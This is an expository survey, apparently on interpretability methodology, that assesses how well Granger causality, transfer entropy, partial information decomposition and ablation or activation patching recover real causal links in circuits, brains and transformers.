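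*Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) classes both the thermostat and the one-time pad as fine-tuned, meaning that a variable is independent of its causes even though the causal links alone do not require it. Testing the sources jointly reveals the influence in a one-time pad but not in a perfect thermostat, because the indoor temperature there never varies.

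Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that adjusts its output to hold a variable steady against a randomly changing disturbance. The output and the disturbance both act directly on the controlled variable, but their correlations with it were 0.002 and 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the two are connected only through the controlled variable.

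These are correlations, so they don't show that transfer entropy would also be zero. In Kennaway's controller, the controlled variable sets the rate at which the output changes, and a measure that uses closely spaced samples could detect this effect. Kennaway acknowledges that mutual information can reveal a link between a variable and its rate of change when correlation does not. But mutual information also misses the link if the samples are too far apart.

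The same problem arises in testing whether a central bank's policy affects the economy. Rodríguez and Rowe (2005), in *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, suppose that the Federal Reserve sets the money supply to keep US output on a steady path. Any remaining fluctuations in output come from the Fed's forecasting errors, which are unrelated to anything it knew at the time, including the money supply. Money would then fail to Granger-cause output because the Fed was using it effectively to stabilize output.

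Hong Kong provided a test of this, because US policy affected its economy but was not meant to stabilize it. Hong Kong had fixed its currency to the US dollar, so it in effect imported US monetary policy. In quarterly data from 1986 to 1999, US policy Granger-caused Hong Kong's output but not US output, as predicted. The evidence is thin, because the data cover only 56 quarters and a simpler version of the test also showed weak signs of an effect on US output.

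Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, describes model economies in which a policy instrument is effective but does not Granger-cause its target. In some of them the target Granger-causes the instrument because policymakers respond to the target, so the test indicates influence only in the wrong direction. Keating and Smith (2018), in *The Optimal Monetary Instrument*, found that one measure of the money supply stabilized inflation in a simulated economy better than the other instruments they considered. It was also the only one that did not Granger-cause prices, so a central bank choosing by Granger's test would have rejected it.

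Including both causes in a regression does not necessarily help. The economist Nick Rowe, quoted in The American Prospect, considers a driver who uses the gas pedal to hold a car's speed constant over hills. A regression of speed on both pedal and hills would capture the driver's forecasting errors, not the true effect of either one. It could recover the pedal's effect if the driver's foot also moved at random. Likewise, in a deterministic network, C would need some variation that R does not determine.

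None of these sources measures how often components cancel in a transformer. The argument that cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence is weak there, because training does not set weights independently at random. If cancelling a feature reduces the network's errors, training may well produce a head that cancels it.

### What the size of a score leaves out

In a 2017 critique of Granger causality in neuroscience, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon argued that the usual estimates are unreliable, and that even the true score does not reflect how the receiving component behaves. Both objections appear in Stokes's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*.

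The first objection is to fitting Granger's two regressions separately. Suppose Y has a memory and X is a noisy copy of Y's previous value. A regression that includes Y's past can predict X from just one past value, but without Y's past, even very old values of X improve the prediction slightly, because each is another noisy reading of Y. Including too few past values biases the score, and including many makes it erratic. When the analyst splits the score by frequency to see which rhythms pass from Y to X, some estimates can be negative, which is impossible for the true score.

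Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation and found the same problem with separate regressions, but not when they derived both predictions from a single fitted model. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, got similar results from 10,000 simulated recordings, and *Granger-Geweke causality* (2018) reports that two other estimation methods also avoid the problem. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, agreed that using a single model solves the problem, but noted that many analysts still fit two.

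That resolves the first objection, which also matters less when a researcher records attention heads once per prompt, because the regressions then have a fixed list of predictors instead of an indefinitely long past.

The second objection is about what the score means. Suppose X keeps a fraction c of its previous value, then adds Y's previous value and some fresh noise:

Xₜ = cXₜ₋₁ + Yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Y and e are independent random series with variance 1. Both regressions include X's own past, which accounts for the first term in each, so F is ln 2, or about 0.69, for any value of c.

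| Fraction that X keeps (c) | F from Y to X | Variance of X | Total later change in X after raising Y once by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 100.5 | 100 |

The same push to Y has a total effect 100 times as large in the last row as in the first, but the score does not change. Stokes and Purdon showed this with a source that oscillates at 50 cycles per second and receivers that resonate at 10, 30 or 50. The receivers behave very differently, but at every frequency the Granger score is the same for all three. Neuroscientists usually want to explain the rhythms they observe in the receiver, so Stokes and Purdon consider a measure that leaves out the receiver's dynamics unsuitable.

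Faes and colleagues confirmed the result but called it "absolutely reasonable". In their view, the score measures the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the source. An analyst who wants the absolute amount can multiply that share by the receiver's total power, which does depend on the receiver's dynamics.

Barnett and colleagues reply that this independence was already known and that Granger causality measures directed information flow, not physical mechanism. To study mechanism, they recommend other methods, such as dynamic causal modelling, which compares specific hypotheses about a circuit. Those methods require well-founded hypotheses, whereas Granger causality can be used to explore data without them. Stokes and Purdon accept the distinction but expect researchers to read "information flow" as mechanism anyway, because researchers need to give their results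 a meaning.

Both sides are right about the mathematics, and the invariance is useful for some purposes. Barrett and Barnett point out that F also stays the same if an analyst changes the units of either series, while regression coefficients do not. But F does not measure how much a network's behaviour would change without a component, because it does not distinguish the rows of the table above.

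*When Two Become One* recommends using transfer entropy only to test whether an influence exists, and measuring its strength another way. This advice helps little in a transformer, because nearly every permitted link has some effect.

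## Does splitting information into shared and joint parts help explain attention heads?

When two sources provide information jointly, conditional measures attribute it to whichever source the analyst adds second. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, measures this information separately, as synergy. It splits what two sources provide about a target into four parts, called atoms: redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each source.

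In 2026, researchers used this method to argue that language models have a "synergistic core" of attention heads in their middle layers. Disabling those heads does more damage than disabling random ones, but it is much less clear that synergy is the reason. The synergy score also depends on a head's depth, and it can be high for unrelated heads.

### Choosing a rule for redundancy

If R is the redundant information, U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts and S is the synergy, then

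I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These three equations have four unknowns, so, as Barrett explains, they determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy. In the AND gate, for example, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits, but redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits. The analyst needs a further definition to determine its value.

The studies of attention heads use the minimum rule, which sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). The other three atoms then follow from the equations.

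| Target, with X₁ and X₂ as fair bits | Each source alone (bits) | Both sources (bits) | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, with X₂ unrelated | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (from X₁) | 0 |
| X₁, with X₂ an exact copy of it | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ AND X₂, independent | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The pair (X₁, X₂), independent | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

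The first two rows are as expected, but the last is strange. Each source provides a different bit of the target, yet the rule gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Another definition, BROJA, gives one unique bit for each source and no synergy.

Different definitions also give different amounts of synergy for the AND gate. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a definition based on privacy, in which synergy is the most anyone can reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone. The best strategy is to reveal only whether the inputs differ, which provides 0.31 bits instead of the minimum rule's 0.50. They note that no definition can have all the properties researchers want, so none is best for every purpose. Researchers are still proposing new ones. *An information-geometric formulation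 of distributed computation* (2026), for example, defines synergy first instead of redundancy.

There is a good argument for the minimum rule when the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number. Barrett proved that in this case it is the only rule under which redundancy and unique information depend solely on how each source separately relates to the target. The proof does not extend to targets made up of several numbers.

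### Sixteen atoms for two time series

*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to components that change over time. It treats two components' present values as the sources and the pair of their next values as the target. At each step, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, one atom is the information that is unique to the first component now and redundant at the next step.

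*DIPHINE* (2026) presents a neural estimator for these atoms and notes that transfer entropy is a sum of some of them. Transfer entropy from the first component to the second is the sum of four atoms. These cover information that starts out either unique to the first component or synergistic, and at the next step becomes either unique to the second component or redundant. The studies of attention heads use two other atoms, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy, so their scores do not measure transfer from one head to another.

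### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families.

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten for each of six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue.
2. Have it generate 100 tokens per prompt, and record the norm of every head's output at each token.
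3. For every pair of heads, calculate the persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, averaged over the prompts.
4. Average each head's values over all its pairs, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

DeepSeek V2 Lite sends each token through a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and the team scored those instead of heads.

In all these models, the middle layers had the highest ranks and the early and late layers had the lowest. The team examined saved copies of Pythia-1B from different stages of training and found that this pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually. An earlier study applied the same measures to human brain scans and found more redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions linked to complex thought.

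To test whether the high-ranking heads matter, the team then switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from their original values. The probabilities moved further than when the team switched off heads in random order. The team also added Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

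Finally, they trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They did this with supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce written solutions, and with reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for its own successful attempts. The table compares the resulting accuracy on MATH.

| Comparison | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
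|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | No significant difference | Synergistic better, g ≈ 1.4, p < 0.05 |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | No significant difference | Synergistic better, g ≈ 5.0, p < 0.001 |
| Random half against redundant half | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. It doesn't give the gain in percentage points, and a value as high as 5.0 may partly reflect how similar the runs were. Each group had only five reinforcement-learning runs, so the 95% interval around 1.4 is wide, from about 0 to nearly 3. Each run's reported accuracy is its best from six checkpoints, so all the accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

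Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of training, arguing that reinforcement learning promotes generalization while supervised training promotes memorization. But the two kinds of training also used different datasets. Moreover, finding a significant result in one setting and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the settings differ. Showing that would require comparing the two gains directly.

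### Synergy or depth?

These experiments compare heads mostly from the middle layers with heads from anywhere in the model. Suppose a model has 30 layers of 8 heads, and only the 80 heads in the middle 10 layers matter for mathematics, all equally. If 60 heads were chosen by a score that simply favoured the middle layers, all 60 would matter. A random set of 60 would include only about 20 that matter, so disturbing the random set would do less harm even if synergy were irrelevant.

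A fair control would use random heads, with the same number from each layer as in the group being tested. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control, and their appendix contains only a list of the prompts.

Depth could also explain the fine-tuning result. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, during training with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The middle layers, around layer 12, changed most, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. If reinforcement learning works mainly by changing the middle layers, a model that can train its middle heads should improve more, regardless of how synergistic those heads are.

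Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) later repeated the method in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, scoring heads in five models while each answered ten school mathematics questions. They then removed heads from Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, slowest when they removed the most redundant heads first, and at a rate in between when they removed heads in random order. They left out the first and last layers but drew the random heads from all the remaining layers, so the depth of the heads could still explain the result.

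Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues strengthen the case for a layer-matched control. When they skipped whole layers, skipping the middle ones tended to disturb later layers the most. They also trained classifiers to recognize patterns such as ABBA from what each layer adds to the residual stream, using one vocabulary ("cat dog dog cat") for training and another ("oil pig pig oil") for testing. The classifiers did best on middle layers. This is good evidence that middle layers represent abstract patterns, and it doesn't depend on a synergy score.

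How the score changes across layers also depends on what researchers record. When Zhang and colleagues used only the norms of the feed-forward networks' outputs, synergy rose gradually with depth. The clear peak in the middle-to-late layers appeared once they included attention.

### High synergy between unrelated heads

The minimum rule can also give high persistent synergy for two heads that do not interact. The table shows the values it gives for two Gaussian series, each of which depends on its own previous value plus new noise. Neither series affects the other, and any correlation between them comes from shared noise.

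| Correlation of each head's norm with its own previous value | Correlation between the heads | Persistent synergy (bits) | Persistent redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1 (identical) | 0 | 0.74 |

The cause is the same as for the pair of independent bits. The target consists of both heads' next values, and each head predicts a different half of it. The rule counts these separate predictions as part redundancy and part synergy. In the second row, persistent synergy equals the total information the heads' present values provide about their next values, and four of the other atoms are negative.

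A head can therefore score as highly synergistic because its norm changes slowly and differs from other heads' norms. This may be why removing such heads does so much damage, since no other head has the same function. But that would not show that the heads integrate information.

Comparing trained with untrained models doesn't rule this out, because training can change how steady and how similar the norms are. A better test would pair each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt, which would preserve how each series depends on its own past but remove any interaction between the two heads. If the middle layers still scored highest, interaction between heads could not be the reason.

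The same pattern may have appeared when *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* applied the decomposition to a very different network, the 16 channels of its neural cellular automaton. Synergy was the largest of the three atoms it reports, unique information was about half as large, and redundancy was negligible. If the study used the minimum rule, unrelated channels with equal memory would produce the same proportions.

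Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation of using norms. The norm of a head's output, like the norm of the residual stream, can miss information that later layers need.

Other studies use "redundancy" and "synergy" in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. He et al. (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, called attention layers redundant if a model could do without them, and found such layers even in randomly initialized models. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found redundancy in every group of three heads it scored, including in the first layer of GPT-2. In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads had the same mutual information, 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the value any two heads would get from 500 examples with no repeated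 outputs, so it may reflect the sample size more than the heads.

### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

AI researchers often call a behaviour emergent when they can't trace it to a system's individual parts. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent "only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes", and apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study, their main example within language models.

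In one experiment, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups passed two tests for emergence, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, meaning that the agents played different roles while working towards the same goal. This counts against treating synergy alone as a sign of ability.

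A shared vocabulary would help, and the proposal makes testable predictions. For example, Riedl and Rosas predict that when a model suddenly generalizes after memorizing its training data, it shifts from redundancy to synergy. But the criterion for emergence is easy to satisfy. Under the minimum rule, even a sum of two independent sources contains synergy, although few people would call addition emergent.

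Their practical test compares how well a system-wide quantity V predicts its own next value with how well the parts predict it:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

A positive Ψ indicates synergy, but Ψ can be positive even when the parts have no connection. Suppose two unrelated shops have equally variable weekly sales, each shop's sales have a correlation of 0.8 with its sales the week before, and V is their combined sales. If the sales are Gaussian, V provides 0.74 bits about its own next value and each shop's sales provide 0.28 bits, so Ψ is 0.74 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.18 bits.

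Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing scores with those from suitably shuffled data, which could expose such cases if the shuffling preserves each part's own memory. They say pairwise synergy rankings of language-model components need this comparison, and that synergy in recorded data does not establish a causal role. Yet they also call the synergistic core "causally necessary" for tasks that require integration. The ablations show that the selected heads matter, but without a layer-matched control they don't show that synergy identifies the important heads better than depth does.

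They argue that simpler measures are not enough because those measures mix synergy with redundancy. They offer the full decomposition mainly as a way to interpret other measures, and do not insist that everyone calculate it. That is easier to defend than using a positive score as proof of emergence.

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), sets a different standard, describing emergent properties as ones that a simpler theory with fewer variables can capture in place of the detailed mechanism. By that standard, high synergy between heads would not be enough to show emergence. Researchers would also need a simpler description of the model that accounts for what it does.

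## How well do the measures recover circuits whose wiring is known?

Most of the errors described so far come from small examples built to expose one fault at a time, which can't show how often the measures are wrong in a working circuit. Researchers have therefore tested the measures on evolved logic circuits, the nervous system of a crab and a simulated computer chip, where they knew the connections. The measures mostly did better than chance. But real links are rare in a large system, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false links than real ones.

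### Evolved logic circuits

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used a genetic algorithm to evolve "digital brains", networks of 16 binary neurons. Logic gates with two inputs set the neurons' next values. In one task, the network had to detect which way a stimulus moved across two sensors. In the other, it had to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the delay between two ears. For each task, 100 runs of evolution produced 98 perfect circuits for motion detection and 71 for sound localization.

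The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers recorded every neuron without noise, on every possible input. They did not have to bin the values, and one step of history was enough because each state depends only on the one before. They calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons and counted any value above zero as a link. To identify the true links, they worked out each neuron's next value as a logical function of all the others, which let them ignore wires that have no effect.

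| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real links found (hit rate) | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Share of unlinked pairs reported as links (false-alarm rate) | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Real links found per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links reported per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Share of reported links that were real | 26% | 18% |

The first two rows look respectable, but the last one does not. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's possible link to itself, and the hit rate implies that only about 9 of those pairs were really linked in a motion-detection brain. Finding 73.1% of 9 links gives 6.8 hits, while 7.7% of the other 247 pairs gives 19 false alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of pairs that are linked, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

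share of reported links that are real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Choosing pairs at random would be right 3.6% of the time, so transfer entropy was about seven times better than guessing. Still, roughly three in four of the links it reported were wrong. For half of the reported links to be real at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.8%.

Counting every positive value as a link is a harsh test, and a higher threshold would remove some false links but also some real ones. The recordings were also very short. Each trial lasted three updates, so the 16 motion trials supplied 48 updates and the five sound trials only 15. With 15 updates, two unrelated neurons that turn on or off at random with equal probability would have an average estimated transfer entropy of about 0.1 bits, compared with 0.03 bits with 48. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami conclude that accuracy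 depends strongly on the task, but some of the difference between the two tasks may come from the length of the recordings. They couldn't collect more data, because a deterministic brain does the same thing every time it repeats a trial.

They attribute the missed links to gates such as XOR and AND, whose inputs act jointly. They used the gates each brain needed for its task to estimate how much information flow transfer entropy would measure correctly. They estimated that it would correctly account for 3.31 bits and misestimate 1.33 bits in a motion-detection brain, compared with 3.95 and 2.39 bits in a sound-localization brain.

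Some of the false links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influenced it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that this can happen when a signal repeats. For example, it can happen if neuron A cycles through 0, 0, 1 and neuron B copies A's previous value.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When A is 0, its next value could be 0 or 1. B's current value is enough to tell which, because it shows whether A has just started the cycle or is halfway through it. The transfer entropy from B to A is therefore 0.67 bits, the same as from A to B. Conditioning on two past values of the target removes both the false link and the real one, because each neuron's next value can then be predicted perfectly from its own past. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami likewise warn that, in systems this small, longer histories reduce false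 alarms but cause more misses.

### A crab's stomach rhythm

The same thing happens in a living circuit. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder, 2011) studies the neurons that drive the food-filtering part of a crab's stomach. Three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire in a repeating sequence. Physiologists had already mapped their connections, which are all inhibitory except for the electrical coupling inside the pacemaker, the group of cells that sets the rhythm. PY has no connection to PD.

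In recordings from four crabs, Granger's test found links from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD. The first two are real, but the link from PY to PD is false, and it appeared in all four animals. PD reliably fires after PY because PD is part of the pacemaker, which has reached its next beat by then. The test also missed three of the circuit's five connections.

The team used 400 milliseconds of history, about 40% of a cycle. They note that a whole cycle of a neuron's own history would predict its activity so well that other neurons would seem to have no influence, as with A and B.

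To test whether the rhythm caused the errors, they simulated three neurons with the same wiring that fired irregularly. Granger's test now found four of the five connections, narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06) and did not report the false one. In 84 more realistic models, the false connection's average score was 0.22 when the model had a normal rhythm and 0.15 when the rhythm was abnormal. The rhythm contributes, but 0.15 is still a large score for a connection that does not exist, since scores from the real crabs were typically around 0.2.

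Kispersky and colleagues also compared each Granger score in the 84 models with the strength of the connection and found no relationship. Strength explained at most 5% of the variation in the scores. The models were 12 networks, each run at seven temperatures, so they are less varied than 84 separate networks would be. The researchers think the score combines the connection's strength with the receiving neuron's own tendency to fire, and that one can offset the other.

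A connection's Granger score can change even when the connection does not. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* simulates two brain regions that inhibit each other. In the simulation, strengthening one connection raises its Granger score and lowers the score of the other connection, which has not changed.

*Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011), a commentary on the crab study, predicts worse problems in vertebrates. Vertebrate brains have many spare neurons, so a circuit can keep producing the same pattern after losing some of its connections. The pattern then reveals little about which connections exist. This prediction is plausible, but the crab study did not test it.

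### Unlimited data from every neuron

Das and Fiete (2020) tested whether complete recordings would solve the problem. They simulated neurons arranged in a ring, each with the same pattern of connections to the rest (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). They then strengthened or weakened all the connections together, without changing the pattern.

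When the connections were strong, a wide range of inference methods reported links between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected, even with unlimited data from every cell. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the error to a mismatch between the statistical model and the network's actual dynamics. A slightly wrong model can't fully account for correlations that arise through indirect connections, so fitting it adds false direct links to account for the rest. Granger's linear regressions can produce the same error because few real networks are linear.

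As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the network's activity and recording what happens just afterwards, while the network is far from its usual state. They suggest that with enough of this data, simple correlations could give better estimates of the wiring than sophisticated methods applied to undisturbed activity. This is a crude intervention that does not require control over individual neurons.

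Recordings alone can be enough to recover the wiring in some systems. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted a model of spiking to a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons and misclassified less than 1% of the possible connections under ideal conditions. At that error rate, at least 90% of the reported links are real if one pair in ten is connected, but the share could be as low as half if only one pair in a hundred is. The method is neither Granger causality nor transfer entropy. Activity in balanced random networks like this one is also usually only weakly correlated, which Das and Fiete describe as the easy case.

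### A microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors. For the Granger analysis, they averaged transistor switching within each of five regions while the chip started up three early video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. These averages resemble the signal from an electrode in the brain, which picks up the combined activity of many cells.

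Granger's test correctly found that the decoders, which interpret instructions, affect the status bits, and that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording concluded that the analysis gave little insight into how the chip works.

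Intervening did not help much either, because whether a game starts is too coarse an outcome to show what a transistor does. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 stopped just one game, but calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because transistors perform simple functions such as parts of an addition.

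In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) studied the same chip with a finer outcome measure. They perturbed each transistor and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed an effect. They then scored each pair using undisturbed recordings and compared the rankings with the perturbation results.

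The table gives averages for *Donkey Kong*. The first column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The second, average precision, is roughly the share of real links among the highest-ranked pairs, averaged over different cut-offs.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
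| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Network trained on known links | 0.97 | 0.48 |

AUROC makes all four methods look good because it is unaffected by how rare the links are. With 300 real links among 36,000 pairs, a method that found 80% of the links and wrongly flagged 5% of the unlinked pairs would report 240 real links and 1,785 false ones.

Granger causality can in principle identify the direction of a link, which correlation and mutual information cannot, but its average precision was no higher than theirs. In one period, its AUROC was only 0.58.

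The last row shows that the recordings contain more evidence of influence than the standard measures extract. Wang and Kording trained a network on pairs from half of the transistors, using the perturbation results as the correct answers, and tested it on the other half at different times. It did about as well on the other two games. But it learned to recognize influence in this chip, and the same kind of network trained on simulated brain scans did less well on simulations that differed greatly from its training data.

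Wang and Kording also found that a transistor's influence changes from moment to moment. Perturbing one transistor affected many others at one time and barely any at another. Perturbing a second transistor had no effect on the transistors it was wired to. A wiring diagram is therefore an imperfect standard for testing the measures, because it shows which influences are possible but not which occurred during the recording.

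### What a test on transformers would need

No one appears to have published a test of Granger causality or transfer entropy on a transformer with a known circuit. Neither Barham's abstract nor Mechanistic Validity reports one.

The measures could be tested on transformers built to implement known circuits. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that compiles a human-readable program into a transformer, so the researcher knows exactly what each part does. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that these compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. That would make the test too easy, since any of these measures would correctly give a score of zero to a component that always outputs zero. *InterpBench* instead trains transformers to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models.

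A fair test should score only the links that the architecture permits. Suppose a model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 50 real links between them. Of the 20,592 ordered pairs of heads, only 9,504 are possible links. A method that ranked the permitted pairs at random, above all the impossible ones, would have an AUROC of 0.77 on all pairs without using any activations.

Applied to the permitted pairs, the hit and false-alarm rates from the motion-detection brains would give about 37 real links and 728 false ones, so 5% of the reported links would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.4%. Researchers testing a measure therefore need to report the share of reported links that are real, as well as the hit rate.

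It also needs a definition of a real link. Researchers could change a head's output only where one later head reads it, and count a link if the later head's output changes by more than a threshold chosen in advance. They would need a threshold because nearly every permitted link in a trained transformer has some effect.

The planted circuits should include the cases most likely to cause errors, such as two unconnected heads that read the same feature, duplicate heads, an XOR, and two heads that cancel each other out. Reporting each case separately would show which errors a method makes, while an average over easy circuits could hide them.

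The analyst has to choose the number of prompts, the summary of each activation and the substitute for the target's past before checking the results against the known wiring. With so many choices, some combination could easily reproduce one known circuit by chance. Choosing the settings on some models and testing them on others, as Wang and Kording did with their transistors, would prevent this. The test should also include plain correlation for comparison, since it did as well as Granger causality on the microprocessor.

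## What do interventions on a network measure instead?

An intervention measures how much a network's behaviour changes when a researcher overwrites the value of one of its components. Shared inputs can't create a false link between the component and the behaviour, because the researcher sets the value independently of the component's usual inputs. But the result depends on the replacement value, and the rest of the network can change in response.

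### Replacing one head's output

Researchers often try these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, using prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The usual score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 2.57 for the intact model.

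Testing a head takes three steps.

1. Run the prompt and record the margin.
2. Run it again, overwriting the head's output with a replacement and letting the later layers recompute.
3. Subtract the new margin from the original one.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin when the right answer is "Mary" and subtracts 1 when it is "John", and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The head's average contribution is then +1.

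| Method | Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | 3 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many prompts | 2 |
| Resampling ablation | Its output on a randomly chosen prompt | 0 or 4, averaging 2 |
| Activation patching | Its output on the matching prompt where Mary gives the drink | 4 |

Only zero ablation counts the constant +1 that the head adds regardless of the names. A head with the same output on every prompt scores zero under the other three methods, as it does under mutual information and transfer entropy. Mean ablation has a different drawback here, because it sets the head's total contribution to +1, a value it never takes on a real prompt. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of this research, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that different replacements will single out different kinds of components.

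### Direct and indirect effects

Activation patching compares two prompts, and causal mediation analysis defines precisely what it measures. The total effect is the change in the margin from the original prompt to an altered one. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the head, and the direct effect is the part that reaches the output by other routes.

Researchers measure the indirect effect in two ways. In noising, they run the original prompt but give the head its output from the altered prompt. In denoising, they run the altered prompt but restore the head's original output. The results can differ. Suppose, for example, that the head and the rest of the network each supply a 1 on the original prompt and a 0 on the altered one.

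| How the output combines the two | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total effect is the sum of the denoising effect, the direct effect with the head held at its altered value, and this interaction. In the AND row, the interaction accounts for the whole effect.

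Both patterns appear in GPT-2 small. Its name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. One of them has a denoising effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, but a noising effect of only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. It behaves like an input to an OR gate, because other parts of the network compensate when it is noised on the original prompt. Heads that detect the repeated name "John" behave more like inputs to an AND gate. They matter under noising but hardly at all under denoising, because the altered prompts contain three different names and the rest of the network therefore receives no repeated name.

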